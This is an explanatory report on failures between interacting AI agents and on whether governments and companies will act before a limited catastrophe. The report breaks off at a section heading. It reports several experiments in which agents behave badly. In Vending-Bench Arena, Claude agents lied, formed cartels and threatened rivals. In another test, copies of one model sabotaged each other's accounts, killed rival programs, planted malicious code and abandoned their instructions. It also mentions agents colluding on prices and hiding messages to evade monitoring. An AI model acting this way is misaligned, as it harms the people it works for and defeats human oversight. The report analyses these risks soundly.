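# Whether governments and companies will act on failures between AI agents before or after a limited catastrophe

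## How systems of AI agents fail, and what counts as a limited catastrophe

An AI agent is a computer system that plans a task, acts on it through software tools and adjusts to the results with little human direction. Companies already use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents. Two or more agents whose actions affect one another form a multi-agent system, which can do harm even when every agent in it works as its maker intended. It is an open question whether governments and companies will deal with such failures in advance or only after a grave but survivable accident. One difficulty is that a danger nobody can find in any one product is harder to regulate than a defective product.

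### Agents and the links between them

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop. A large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) plans a step, acts using tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Software around the model turns its output into actions, such as running a program, and feeds the results back to it. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no loop, so it does not count as an agent.

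Almost anything can link one agent to another, including a message in plain English, a structured request between programs, or a folder of files that both agents read and change. A company can start a hundred copies of one agent, and each copy counts as a separate agent because it works from its own information. Copies carry a risk that a hundred employees do not, because any flaw in the design is present in all of them.

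An interaction failure is harm that arises from how agents affect one another and cannot be traced to any single agent. An investigator could examine each agent separately and find nothing wrong. In the more familiar case, one agent makes a mistake and others pass it on or enlarge it, but an investigator can still find where the error began, and that agent's owner can repair it. Many of the failures that Reid and colleagues examine are mistakes that spread in this way, so pure interaction failures are not necessarily typical.

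### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most widely used vocabulary for these failures. It distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion according to the agents' objectives and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to follow the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another to follow an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A third model described road scenes to both, and each then chose its action. Although both specialised models followed their own rules correctly, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 for models without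 the special training.

Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, even though cooperating would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. The goals need not be completely opposed, so the term covers overfishing as well as war. Hammond and colleagues cite the GovSim experiment, in which groups of agents fished a shared lake, grazed a common pasture or managed industrial pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 language models tested kept the shared resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Making each agent follow its owner's wishes more closely would not necessarily help, because the owners' interests differ too.

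Collusion is unwanted cooperation, in which agents that are supposed to compete work together at someone else's expense. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017. Economists later found that adoption had raised margins by 28% in local markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with more than one. Nobody has to instruct such programs to collude, since a program that learns from its own results can arrive at high prices because they are more profitable. The evidence is indirect, as the economists inferred collusion from the margins.

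Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI agents get better at communicating. They do not expect the same for conflict and collusion, where more capable agents may produce worse outcomes.

### A book for $23 million

All three categories assume that the agents pursue their goals competently. Systems can also go wrong through simple feedback, as a small case on Amazon shows. In spring 2011 a researcher tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, and the cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91. Michael Eisen, the head of the researcher's laboratory, then watched the page every day until he could work out what the sellers' programs were doing, as he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

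Once a day, the program of a seller named profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. If bordeebook's price at the start of a round is *b*, then:

- profnath moves to 0.9983 × *b*
- bordeebook moves to 1.270589 × 0.9983 × *b*, or about 1.268 × *b*

After *n* rounds the price is therefore *b* × 1.268ⁿ. It doubles about every three rounds and grows tenfold in fewer than ten. Early in his watch, Eisen recorded a price of $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at this rate give $23.7 million, which matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The climb from an ordinary price of $135 to that peak would have taken about 51 rounds, or some seven weeks, which suggests how long the sellers had left their programs unattended.

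Neither rule looks strange by itself. Profnath probably had a copy and wanted to sell it for slightly less than anyone else. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and needed a margin to buy the book elsewhere after an order came in. Against a third seller with a fixed price of $100, profnath's program would have settled at $99.83 and bordeebook's at about $127. The prices kept rising only because the two factors multiplied to more than one, and each seller had chosen only one of them.

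An upper limit in either program would have stopped the climb, so the lack of one could be called a fault in both. But a missing limit does not push a price up, and a seller who tested his program against fixed prices would never have learned that he needed one. This is a general problem with testing. Hammond and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will increasingly interact in use.

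The spiral ended when profnath noticed the price and cut it to $106.23, according to Anderson (2011) in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*. Bordeebook's program then lowered its own price to $134.97. By 23 April the price had climbed back to $237.19, which suggests that the sellers had corrected the number but left the rules mostly unchanged. These programs were far cruder than today's agents, and a language model would probably flag a textbook priced at $23 million, but that helps less where nobody knows in advance what a sensible value would be.

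### Who can control the system

How much anyone can do about a failure like this depends on who governs the agents involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the rules that bind all the agents in an interaction.

In singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. An insurer, for example, could have one agent read claims, another check them and another route them to staff. The insurer sets each agent's goals and permissions, controls the network they run on and can change or stop the whole system. Errors can still spread from one agent to another, and the agents together can behave in ways that no one designed, but the company can at least potentially obtain everything an investigator needs.

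Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment, such as an online marketplace, and accept common rules. Each organisation can inspect and alter only its own agents. The others have different incentives and may have good commercial reasons to keep how their agents work private. Fixing a failure between agents therefore requires an agreement among the members or a decision by the platform's operator. Amazon's marketplace in 2011 worked roughly this way. Either seller could have capped its own price, but only Amazon could have imposed a cap on both.

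In open environments, agents deal over the public internet with parties they do not know, and no authority sets rules for all of them. An organisation can restrict its own agent, check the other side's identity where possible, or refuse to deal. Any further protection depends on voluntary standards and on shared infrastructure, such as registers of agent identities, that no single organisation can supply.

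Each organisation has less control over failures from one setting to the next because the failures still involve the whole system, and the organisation can reach a smaller share of it. The dangers also accumulate, since the cascades that can occur inside one company can also occur in the wider settings. An agent's technical sophistication has little to do with which setting it is in, and even a simple agent is in the hardest setting from the day a company releases it on the open internet.

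Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately built systems of connected agents, apart from coding tools that start helper agents to work in parallel. The firms limited agents that deal with outsiders to narrow tasks. Consumers face fewer internal checks than firms do, and their agents were beginning to use companies' services.

### Near misses, limited catastrophes and warning shots

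A near miss is an event that could have caused grave losses but did not. The book spiral does not qualify because it could not have caused grave losses, though a similar loop in a market for something essential might. International aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes. For AI, the definition is unsettled. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the main definitions and found that the European Union's AI Act counts mainly harm that has already happened, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also admits events that nearly caused harm. California's law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, falls in between. It covers certain deaths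 and injuries, but also a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The researchers found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

A limited catastrophe is an accident with grave losses from which society can recover. The term has no agreed threshold, but a recent survey offers a scale on which to place it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to judge the likely severity of 24 risks over five years. They used five levels, of which the lowest two were "negligible" and "minor". The upper three had these thresholds for physical harm and financial loss:

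| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

On this scale, a limited catastrophe would fall mainly in the "severe" band. That band runs from about a hundred deaths to a million, so it includes both the crash of one airliner and a disaster that kills half a million people, and there is no reason to expect the same political response to both. Part of the "catastrophic" band might also qualify, since societies have recovered from wars and epidemics that killed more than a million people. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in the financial column, where a loss of $50 billion falls between two levels because they raised the threshold for "catastrophic" after a pilot test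 without changing the level below.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI, used a lower threshold. It tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or to $1 billion in damage, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The final version replaced that test with California's definition. Some writers on the race to build advanced AI set no lower bound. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) refers to "a limited, sub-existential disaster", which on its face could mean anything short of human extinction. Two people who predict that a limited catastrophe will bring regulation may therefore be predicting quite different things.

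A warning shot is an accident or near miss that makes people take a larger danger of the same kind seriously. Unlike the other two terms, it is defined by its effect, so a near miss that kills nobody can be a warning shot, and a disaster that people put down to bad luck is not one. The prediction that "a warning shot will wake people up" is therefore true by definition. A useful forecast needs evidence on how often near misses and limited catastrophes become warning shots, and on whether people who take a danger seriously then act on it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a reason to doubt that they will act. In its model of the race, a disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally, so a higher estimate of that harm barely changes the pressure to move first unless governments change the payoffs, for instance through liability.

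### From failure to response

Five things have to happen before a failure between agents leads to a remedy that the public can see.

1. Somebody notices it. This may be the company that runs the agents, a user or a complete outsider.
2. Investigators trace it to its causes. The usual word is attribution, which means establishing which agents, people and design choices produced the outcome.
3. The failure becomes public. A company may tell an authority or the public that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, by duty or by choice, which is incident reporting. Journalists and researchers may also get there first.
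4. Voters and politicians take it up. Political scientists use the term focusing event for a sudden, visible event that moves a problem up the political agenda.
5. Governments or companies answer it with a rule or a change of practice.

The book spiral easily completed three of these steps. A would-be buyer noticed it, Eisen used the posted prices to reconstruct both rules to several decimal places, and he published what he found. It seems to have stopped there, as the only remedy in either account is the reset price. Few failures between AI agents will leave public evidence that is this easy to use.

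If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, all five would succeed only about a third of the time. Real cases will not follow the order so neatly. A company can trace and correct a failure in its own system without telling anyone, so other companies with similar systems learn nothing. Politicians can also act before investigators have finished, and are then likely to target the most visible agent or company.

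A response to an interaction failure can be quick and strict and still miss the cause. A tougher safety test for a single model would not have caught the driving failure, because both models obeyed their rules. An interaction-level measure, meaning a rule or safeguard aimed at what happens between agents, might have caught or prevented it. Such a measure could be a shared convention for emergency vehicles or a test that puts the two models on the same road.

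## How far governments have recognised failures between agents

Governments can recognise a danger to three degrees: they can name it in an official report, publish voluntary guidance, or impose binding duties or fund work on it. Before the agent incidents of 2026, most official work on failures between agents consisted of reports and guidance. Binding rules on AI mostly applied to one model or product at a time.

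### Scientific advice to governments

The broadest official statement is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries. Reid and colleagues note that it covers agents at much greater length than the first edition. The report finds that failures by agents pose distinctive risks because people have fewer opportunities to step in, and that interactions between agents add further risks.

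A person who asks a chatbot for advice can read the answer before acting on it. An agent acts by itself, and a second agent may act on the result before anyone looks at it. Each added agent can therefore remove a chance for someone to notice a mistake.

This is the weakest form of recognition, because a government that backs a scientific assessment accepts that the question deserves attention but takes on no duty to act on it.

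### What Australia's advisers recommend

Australia's industry department has funded more detailed work. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives advice to organisations that control all the agents in a system. In one example, a company uses three agents when it hires a new employee. A personnel agent processes the hire, an IT agent grants access to computer systems, and a finance agent sets up the salary. Testing each agent separately cannot show that the three will work safely together.

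The advice describes six ways in which such systems fail:

- **Cascading failures:** one agent makes an erratic mistake, and others pass it on and reinforce it.
- **Communication failures:** agents misread messages, lose information or get stuck in a conversational loop.
- **Monoculture collapse:** agents built on similar models all fail on the same input.
- **Conformity bias:** agents endorse one another's errors instead of checking them.
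- **Deficient theory of mind:** an agent acts on false assumptions about what another agent knows or is trying to do.
- **Mixed motives:** each agent pursues a sensible objective, but the combined result is worse for everyone, even inside one company.

Monoculture and conformity undermine the obvious safeguard of having a second agent check the first one's work. Suppose each agent misses 10% of errors. If they miss errors independently, 1% get past both. If they run on similar models and miss exactly the same errors, 10% get past both and the second agent adds nothing. Real systems probably fall somewhere in between, and a company cannot find out where by testing the two agents separately.

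Reid and colleagues advise organisations to test in stages, starting where mistakes do little harm and gradually increasing exposure. They recommend combining simulations with records of real use, comparisons against a suitable baseline, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. No single method is reliable enough, because scientists still don't understand the behaviour of language models well. Organisations should be more confident when several methods support the same conclusion.

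The advice helps organisations identify failures and estimate their likelihood, but does not cover how severe they would be, whether they are acceptable or how to treat them. It also focuses on unreliable agents and barely covers deceptive ones, on the grounds that most risks to organisations in 2025 came from models that were not capable enough. An organisation could follow all of the advice and still not know what to do when its purchasing agent deals with a supplier's sales agent.

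Reid and colleagues' follow-up report, published in August 2026, covers agents that cross organisational boundaries in the settings described earlier. It also covers more troubling behaviour, including agents that coordinate through hidden messages to evade monitoring and groups of agents that acquire abilities no single agent has.

For each risk, the researchers identify who can act. For some risks nobody can, and they describe these as coordination gaps that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close. An agent on the open internet may deal with anyone, including parties that have not signed a voluntary agreement and so are not bound by it.

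The researchers also point out that many controls depend on missing tools, such as methods for evaluating many agents together and standards for establishing an agent's identity. Without reliable identities, a company cannot tell whether a hundred agents placing orders represent a hundred customers or just one. If the company blocks an agent for misbehaving, the agent can return under another name. Standards bodies could develop a common form of identification, but it would be of limited use until many organisations adopted it.

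Some ways of overseeing agents rely on properties of current models that future models may lack. For example, a supervisor who reads the messages between agents needs those messages to remain in language that people can understand.

Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations. They offer their map of the gaps as technical input for deciding "where systemic intervention may be warranted", and the report carries a notice that it does not commit the Australian government to any course of action. If neither companies nor voluntary groups can close a gap, government is the obvious remaining candidate. Some gaps may not be worth closing, since the burden of a rule could outweigh the harm it prevents. Australia now has a description of where it might need to act, but no duty or budget to do so.

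### Guidance and standards elsewhere

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The voluntary framework advises organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks before deploying it, make people meaningfully accountable for it, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. Limits on what an agent can access or spend help against failures between agents because they cap the damage, whichever agent caused them. However, an organisation can set such limits only for its own agents.

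The United States has concentrated on technical standards. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, asked the public for information on how to secure AI agents. The following month it began an initiative on standards for agents that can work securely across different systems. The institute has also begun work on identifying agents and determining what they are authorised to do, which is one of the missing tools on the Australian list.

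Such standards should help with miscoordination and impersonation. They are less likely to help with conflict or collusion, since two pricing agents that identify each other correctly and communicate perfectly can still keep prices high, and better communication might make collusion easier.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, has committed about £50 million to Scaling Trust, a programme that funds research on agents that can securely coordinate, negotiate and check one another's claims. This is a larger commitment than a report or a framework, but the programme does not require any company to use the results.

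### Why the EU's AI Act is a poor fit

The European Union has gone further in binding law. Its AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for a product and for the companies that supply or use it. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks they may create. Separate duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

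This approach suits defects that an evaluator can find in a single model. To catch a failure like the one in the driving experiment, a provider would have to test its model with the other model involved, and it may not know in advance which models its product will interact with. Testing every combination also quickly becomes impractical, because twenty different agents can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, not counting different versions and settings.

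Capability is also an unreliable guide to the danger of failures between agents. The Act defines systemic risk by the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so the strictest duties for models fall on the most advanced ones. But the programs that priced a biology book at $23 million were very simple and did little more than multiplication. The German petrol stations used specialised pricing software, and petrol pricing is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Competition law may apply to such cases, but the duties on advanced models would probably not cover them.

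Responsibility is also harder to assign. If two products each meet their requirements and cause harm only in combination, either provider can reasonably ask why it should be the one to change, as either bookseller could have.

The Act covers some interactions between systems, which is a good reply to these criticisms. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that come from interacting with people or other systems. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies that can cause systemic risk.

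A defender of the Act could add that a regulator needs an identifiable company to hold responsible, since it cannot fine an interaction. Many agents also share a small number of models, so correcting one model can improve a very large number of interactions. Saeri and colleagues make the related point that safeguards in a single model or system can reduce several kinds of harm at once.

The reply is strongest where the agents are copies of the same model or come from the same company, because the provider can run them together, observe the result and change all of them. It is weaker where the agents belong to different companies. Article 72 requires a provider to analyse interactions "where relevant", which leaves considerable room for judgement, and it does not entitle the provider to see a competitor's records. Authorities could request documents from both companies after an accident, but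 no one has a clear duty to test the two products together beforehand. The duties for high-risk systems also do not apply yet. Binding EU law therefore covers interactions between agents, but only for some products, and it makes no one responsible for the system as a whole.

### Central bankers on agents that trade

Financial supervisors are used to thinking about a market as a whole, because a trade that is sensible for one firm can be dangerous when every firm makes it at once. Jonathan Hall, then a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, applied this reasoning to AI in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*. He argued that firms would need to test advanced trading programs in simulated markets with many agents, which is an interaction-level measure, and to constrain them with closely monitored limits on risk and losses.

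In *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2025), the Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, warned that AI could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and to react in the same way under stress, which would amplify a shock. This could happen even if no model was faulty and nobody intended harm. The Committee also considered the possibility that a trading model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make stress more likely.

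In July 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the question of market-wide circuit breakers in connection with AI agents that trade. Circuit breakers halt trading when prices move too far. In the United States, for example, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index at most times of the trading day stops trading across the market for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall stops it for the rest of the day.

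This kind of measure has an important advantage over testing individual models because the halt can take effect before anyone knows which agent caused the fall. The halt gives people time to investigate and stops the trades that sustain a feedback loop between programs.

Circuit breakers can also trigger a halt sooner, because traders who expect one may rush to sell before it begins. Learning agents could discover the same tactic. Circuit breakers also rely on conditions that exchanges meet and most other settings do not, including a visible price, an operator who can stop everything and a pause that does little harm. There is no equivalent switch for agents that negotiate privately across the internet, and pausing agents that manage hospital supplies could be dangerous.

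Breeden's question is weaker recognition than a rule would be, but it is unusually specific. Breeden asked about a control on the whole market and named the kind of body that would have to operate it.

### Experts rank other risks higher

Governments may not have gone further partly because the people who advise them are more worried about other things. The best available evidence is the survey by Saeri and colleagues, whose scale of harm the previous section used. It followed the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey had three monthly rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts who took part completed all three.

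One of the 24 risks the survey covered was "multi-agent risks", a category that includes conflict, collusion, cascading failures, new security weaknesses, and a lack of shared information and trust. It is therefore broader than interaction failures in the strict sense.

For each risk in which they claimed expertise, experts distributed 100 percentage points across the scale's five levels, which count from 1 to 5. Consider an expert who gives 5 points to negligible harm, 15 to minor, 30 to substantial, 30 to severe and 20 to catastrophic. The expected severity is then:

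0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.45

In a separate question, all the experts could choose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most over the next five years. The two questions produced these top fives, with severity scored on the assumption that governments and companies add no new AI safeguards:

| Place | Expected severity, out of 5 | Among experts' top three concerns |
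|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous capabilities, 3.49 | Weapons and cyberattacks, 26.8% |
| 2 | Competitive dynamics, 3.49 | Power centralisation, 23.5% |
| 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks, 3.49 | Disinformation and influence, 22.1% |
| 4 | Power centralisation, 3.47 | Loss of consensus reality, 21.6% |
| 5 | False information, 3.44 | Dangerous capabilities, 21.6% |

Multi-agent risks are in neither list, so their expected severity was no higher than 3.44, and no more than 21.6% of the experts put them among their top three concerns. The severity ranking is weak evidence by itself, because only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, and a risk could miss the top five and still score almost as high.

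The estimates of catastrophe are more informative. Saeri and colleagues also asked experts about a scenario in which governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. Even then, the experts on average gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths. Only five risks stayed above 10%. Multi-agent risks were not among them, so their average estimate was between about 5% and 10%, which is low compared with the leading risks but very high for a disaster on that scale.

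These probabilities may be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk without a demonstrated record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best general forecasters do. The comparison between risks is probably more reliable than the absolute numbers, since a general tendency to worry would raise all the numbers. The comparison is still imperfect, because a different group of experts rated the severity of each risk.

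Unfamiliarity does not seem to explain the low ranking. More participants claimed expertise in multi-agent risks (109, or 40.1%) than in weapons and cyberattacks (84) or competitive dynamics (68).

The survey's risk categories may explain some of it. If cooperating agents carried out a cyberattack, an expert could reasonably count the harm under cyberattacks. One participant described multi-agent systems as mainly a catalyst for other risks, and expected transparency and proper controls on deployed systems to deal with many of the problems. Another thought that society would come to depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that nobody could switch them off to diagnose a fault.

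These two experts disagree about whether controlling each AI agent is enough to control a system of them. If it is, governments can reasonably concentrate on individual models, and the low ranking does little harm. Otherwise, ranking the categories separately will understate a danger that spans several of them. The survey had no question about which safeguards would work, so it cannot settle the disagreement.

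The panel is also only an indirect guide to what governments think. According to MIT's summary of the survey, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included national policymakers and experts from the British and South Korean AI safety institutes. But only 12 of the 227 participants who gave their type of employer worked for a government. The final round ended before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

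The panel was clearer about who should act. For nearly all the risks, the typical expert rated developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) as highly or primarily responsible. The typical responsibility rating for users and the affected public was moderate at most, although the experts considered them the most vulnerable.

Experts disagreed about how much responsibility infrastructure providers, the companies that supply computing power, cloud services or data, bear for multi-agent risks. One expert considered them highly responsible because much of the traffic between agents passes through their services, so they could be pressed to require proof of identity for every sensitive request. Across all the risks, however, the panel gave these companies comparatively little responsibility. Saeri and colleagues think that more data would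 not resolve the dispute, because it depends on how much blame a company deserves when it contributes only indirectly to a harm, and on where in the supply chain liability should fall. The dispute matters more for failures between agents than for most other risks, because an infrastructure provider may be the only company able to observe both sides.

Sharing responsibility among many companies could provide several layers of protection, or it could let each one leave the problem to the others. Saeri and colleagues would therefore keep the main responsibility with developers and governments. They also warn that both could weaken at the same time, because a developer that loses business by being careful has a reason to lobby the government for looser rules.

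## What companies do about failures between agents, and what they gain or lose by it

Several of the developers on whom most experts would place the main responsibility have published frontier safety frameworks since 2023. These voluntary documents explain how a company will test its most advanced models and what it will do if one proves dangerous. Most frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In 2025 several developers added manipulation, misalignment (models pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and models that copy themselves, but failures between agents are not among these listed risks.

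### What the frameworks measure

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) is based on "Critical Capability Levels". Google works out how a model could cause severe harm, then sets the level at "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess to do so". The levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research and misalignment. A model that reaches none of them "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk". That is reasonable for harm one model could do by itself, but it leaves open what happens when many such models interact.

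Google tests models with added software and computing power to estimate the abilities of "systems that will likely be produced with the model", which could include systems of several agents. Such a test could show whether a team of agents can carry out a cyberattack, but it would not necessarily show whether agents with ordinary jobs will sabotage each other or fix prices.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by models that institutions rely on, and one concerns automated research. None is specifically for groups of agents. The research threshold comes closest, because a company would probably need many agents to "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers". But it too measures what a group can achieve, and barely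 addresses how the group might go wrong.

For that stage, Anthropic also plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and to search them for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. Investigators would need such logs to reconstruct a failure between agents, but Anthropic's logs would cover only its own work.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so gaps in them matter beyond the companies. But officials can add what companies leave out, as they did for failures between agents in the EU's code of practice.

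### Few tests of groups

Developers usually publish a system card reporting how a new model performed in tests. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), William Anderson, a researcher at the Cooperative AI Foundation, says he found only one test of several agents together, Vending-Bench Arena, apart from some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5. He missed one in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card*, where several agents together scored 86.57% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, against 83.73% for the best single agent. BrowseComp measures performance, so his broader complaint that developers rarely test how groups of agents misbehave still seems fair.

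In Vending-Bench Arena, agents run competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. Anthropic blamed this training together with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out for Opus 4.8, according to William Anderson. Testing agents together exposed a fault that Anthropic could fix on its own. The fix may have made Claude easier for other agents to exploit, since the discarded training was meant to prevent that.

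Another experiment shows that a developer who tests agents only one at a time can miss serious failures in groups. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups built on Mythos 5, an advanced Claude model, were right about 85% of the time, and groups built on the other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time.

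Developers can reply that single agents are not safe yet either. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) cites a benchmark in which no agent had a safety score above 60%. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, agree that safer agents make a safer environment more likely, but want developers to invest as seriously in the conditions under which agents interact. I'd put the safety of single agents first only where companies have not yet let agents interact with one another, and many companies already have.

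### Turf wars and cartels in the laboratory

Anthropic also asked three copies of one model to rewrite a program, each in a different programming language, without telling any copy about the other two. The copies soon treated one another as saboteurs. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another copy's work.

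Anthropic ran this 120 times for each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended with one copy locking out the others or with no settlement. Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace, so greater ability did not simply make the agents peaceful. In several Mythos 5 runs, the copies held a contest to see which version of the program ran best, and the losers abandoned their instructions. This ended the conflict, but in a real company two of the three people who gave the orders would not have got what they asked for.

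Agents colluded with even less encouragement. Three to eight agents sold the same product at the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny through the public list of offers, so a ban on private messages would not have stopped them.

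In a third experiment, agents had to share a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Retrying quickly made sense for each agent, but they all decided to do it at the same time.

The settings were artificial, and every agent was a Claude model. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different information and makers. But it based the turf war on something it had seen in real deployment, and a company has little reason to exaggerate its own products' faults. The research is only weak evidence of foresight because Anthropic published it on 13 August 2026, after that summer's first agent incidents, though the work probably began earlier.

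### How agents identify and call one another

Developers have made more progress on shared protocols, the technical rules that let software from different makers work together. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. In April 2025, Google released Agent2Agent, which lets agents send requests to one another. Two months later, Google handed the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects.

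Under Agent2Agent, an agent's owner publishes a "card" listing the agent's name, internet address, skills and login requirements. Another agent reads the card, logs in if necessary and sends a task. It then receives progress updates, requests for more information and a result. These steps remove some ordinary causes of miscoordination, such as tasks sent in a format the receiver cannot read or missing reports on whether the work is finished.

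A card contains only what the agent's owner chooses to publish, so it cannot show whether the agent is reliable. Anthropic tested how well agents can judge the reliability of other agents. One agent had to make decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four others. One of the four lied at a fixed rate, and the reports overlapped enough for the first agent to catch the lies. As that rate rose, Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

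People handle this problem partly through reputation and law, but Anthropic observes that agents have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". Giving agents lasting identities would make reputations possible, because other agents could remember who had lied. But somebody would still have to keep the record and settle disputes about it.

### What a firm that uses agents can fix alone

Most firms that deploy agents do not train models, so they cannot change an agent's underlying behaviour. They do control its instructions, its access and its role in the firm's work, which is where many failures start. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* summarises work by Cemri and colleagues, who identified 14 ways in which systems of language-model agents fail. Some of these failures come from poor specification, such as unclear tasks, and others from agents working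 at cross purposes.

The turf war had both causes. Three users gave contradictory orders for one program, and every copy had enough power over the shared machine to lock out the others. A firm could have prevented the fight by making one person responsible for the program and withholding administrator rights. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents in live use on email and the chat service Discord, also found that small misunderstandings can grow into destructive actions when it is unclear who has authority.

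Lawyers have begun to give similar advice. HCR Law's *When The AI Ghosts Start Talking To Each Other* (2026) recommends that firms cut unnecessary connections between systems, keep full records, test whether systems influence one another and decide in advance who can suspend them. It also warns about hidden connections, such as a shared database. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, includes traceable identity, auditability and "multi-agent stability" among its principles for managing agents.

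These measures work less well once another firm's agent is involved:

| Failure | What one firm can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear handoff | Give each task one owner and require confirmation | Make a supplier's agent confirm |
| Missing logs | Record its own agents' messages and actions | See the supplier's records or instructions |
| Excessive permissions | Restrict its own agents' access and spending | Restrict the supplier's agents |
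| Similar models failing together | Use different models internally | Choose the models that other firms use |
| Price spiral | Cap its own prices | Stop two other firms' programs |

The firm can also refuse to deal with outside agents, but then it loses the business they would bring. Even inside one firm, records may not help people stop a failure in time. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene, and a supervisor could not have read 2.4 million job requests while the queue was filling. In such cases an automatic limit on each agent's requests is more useful than a better log.

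### Why a useful safeguard may not pay

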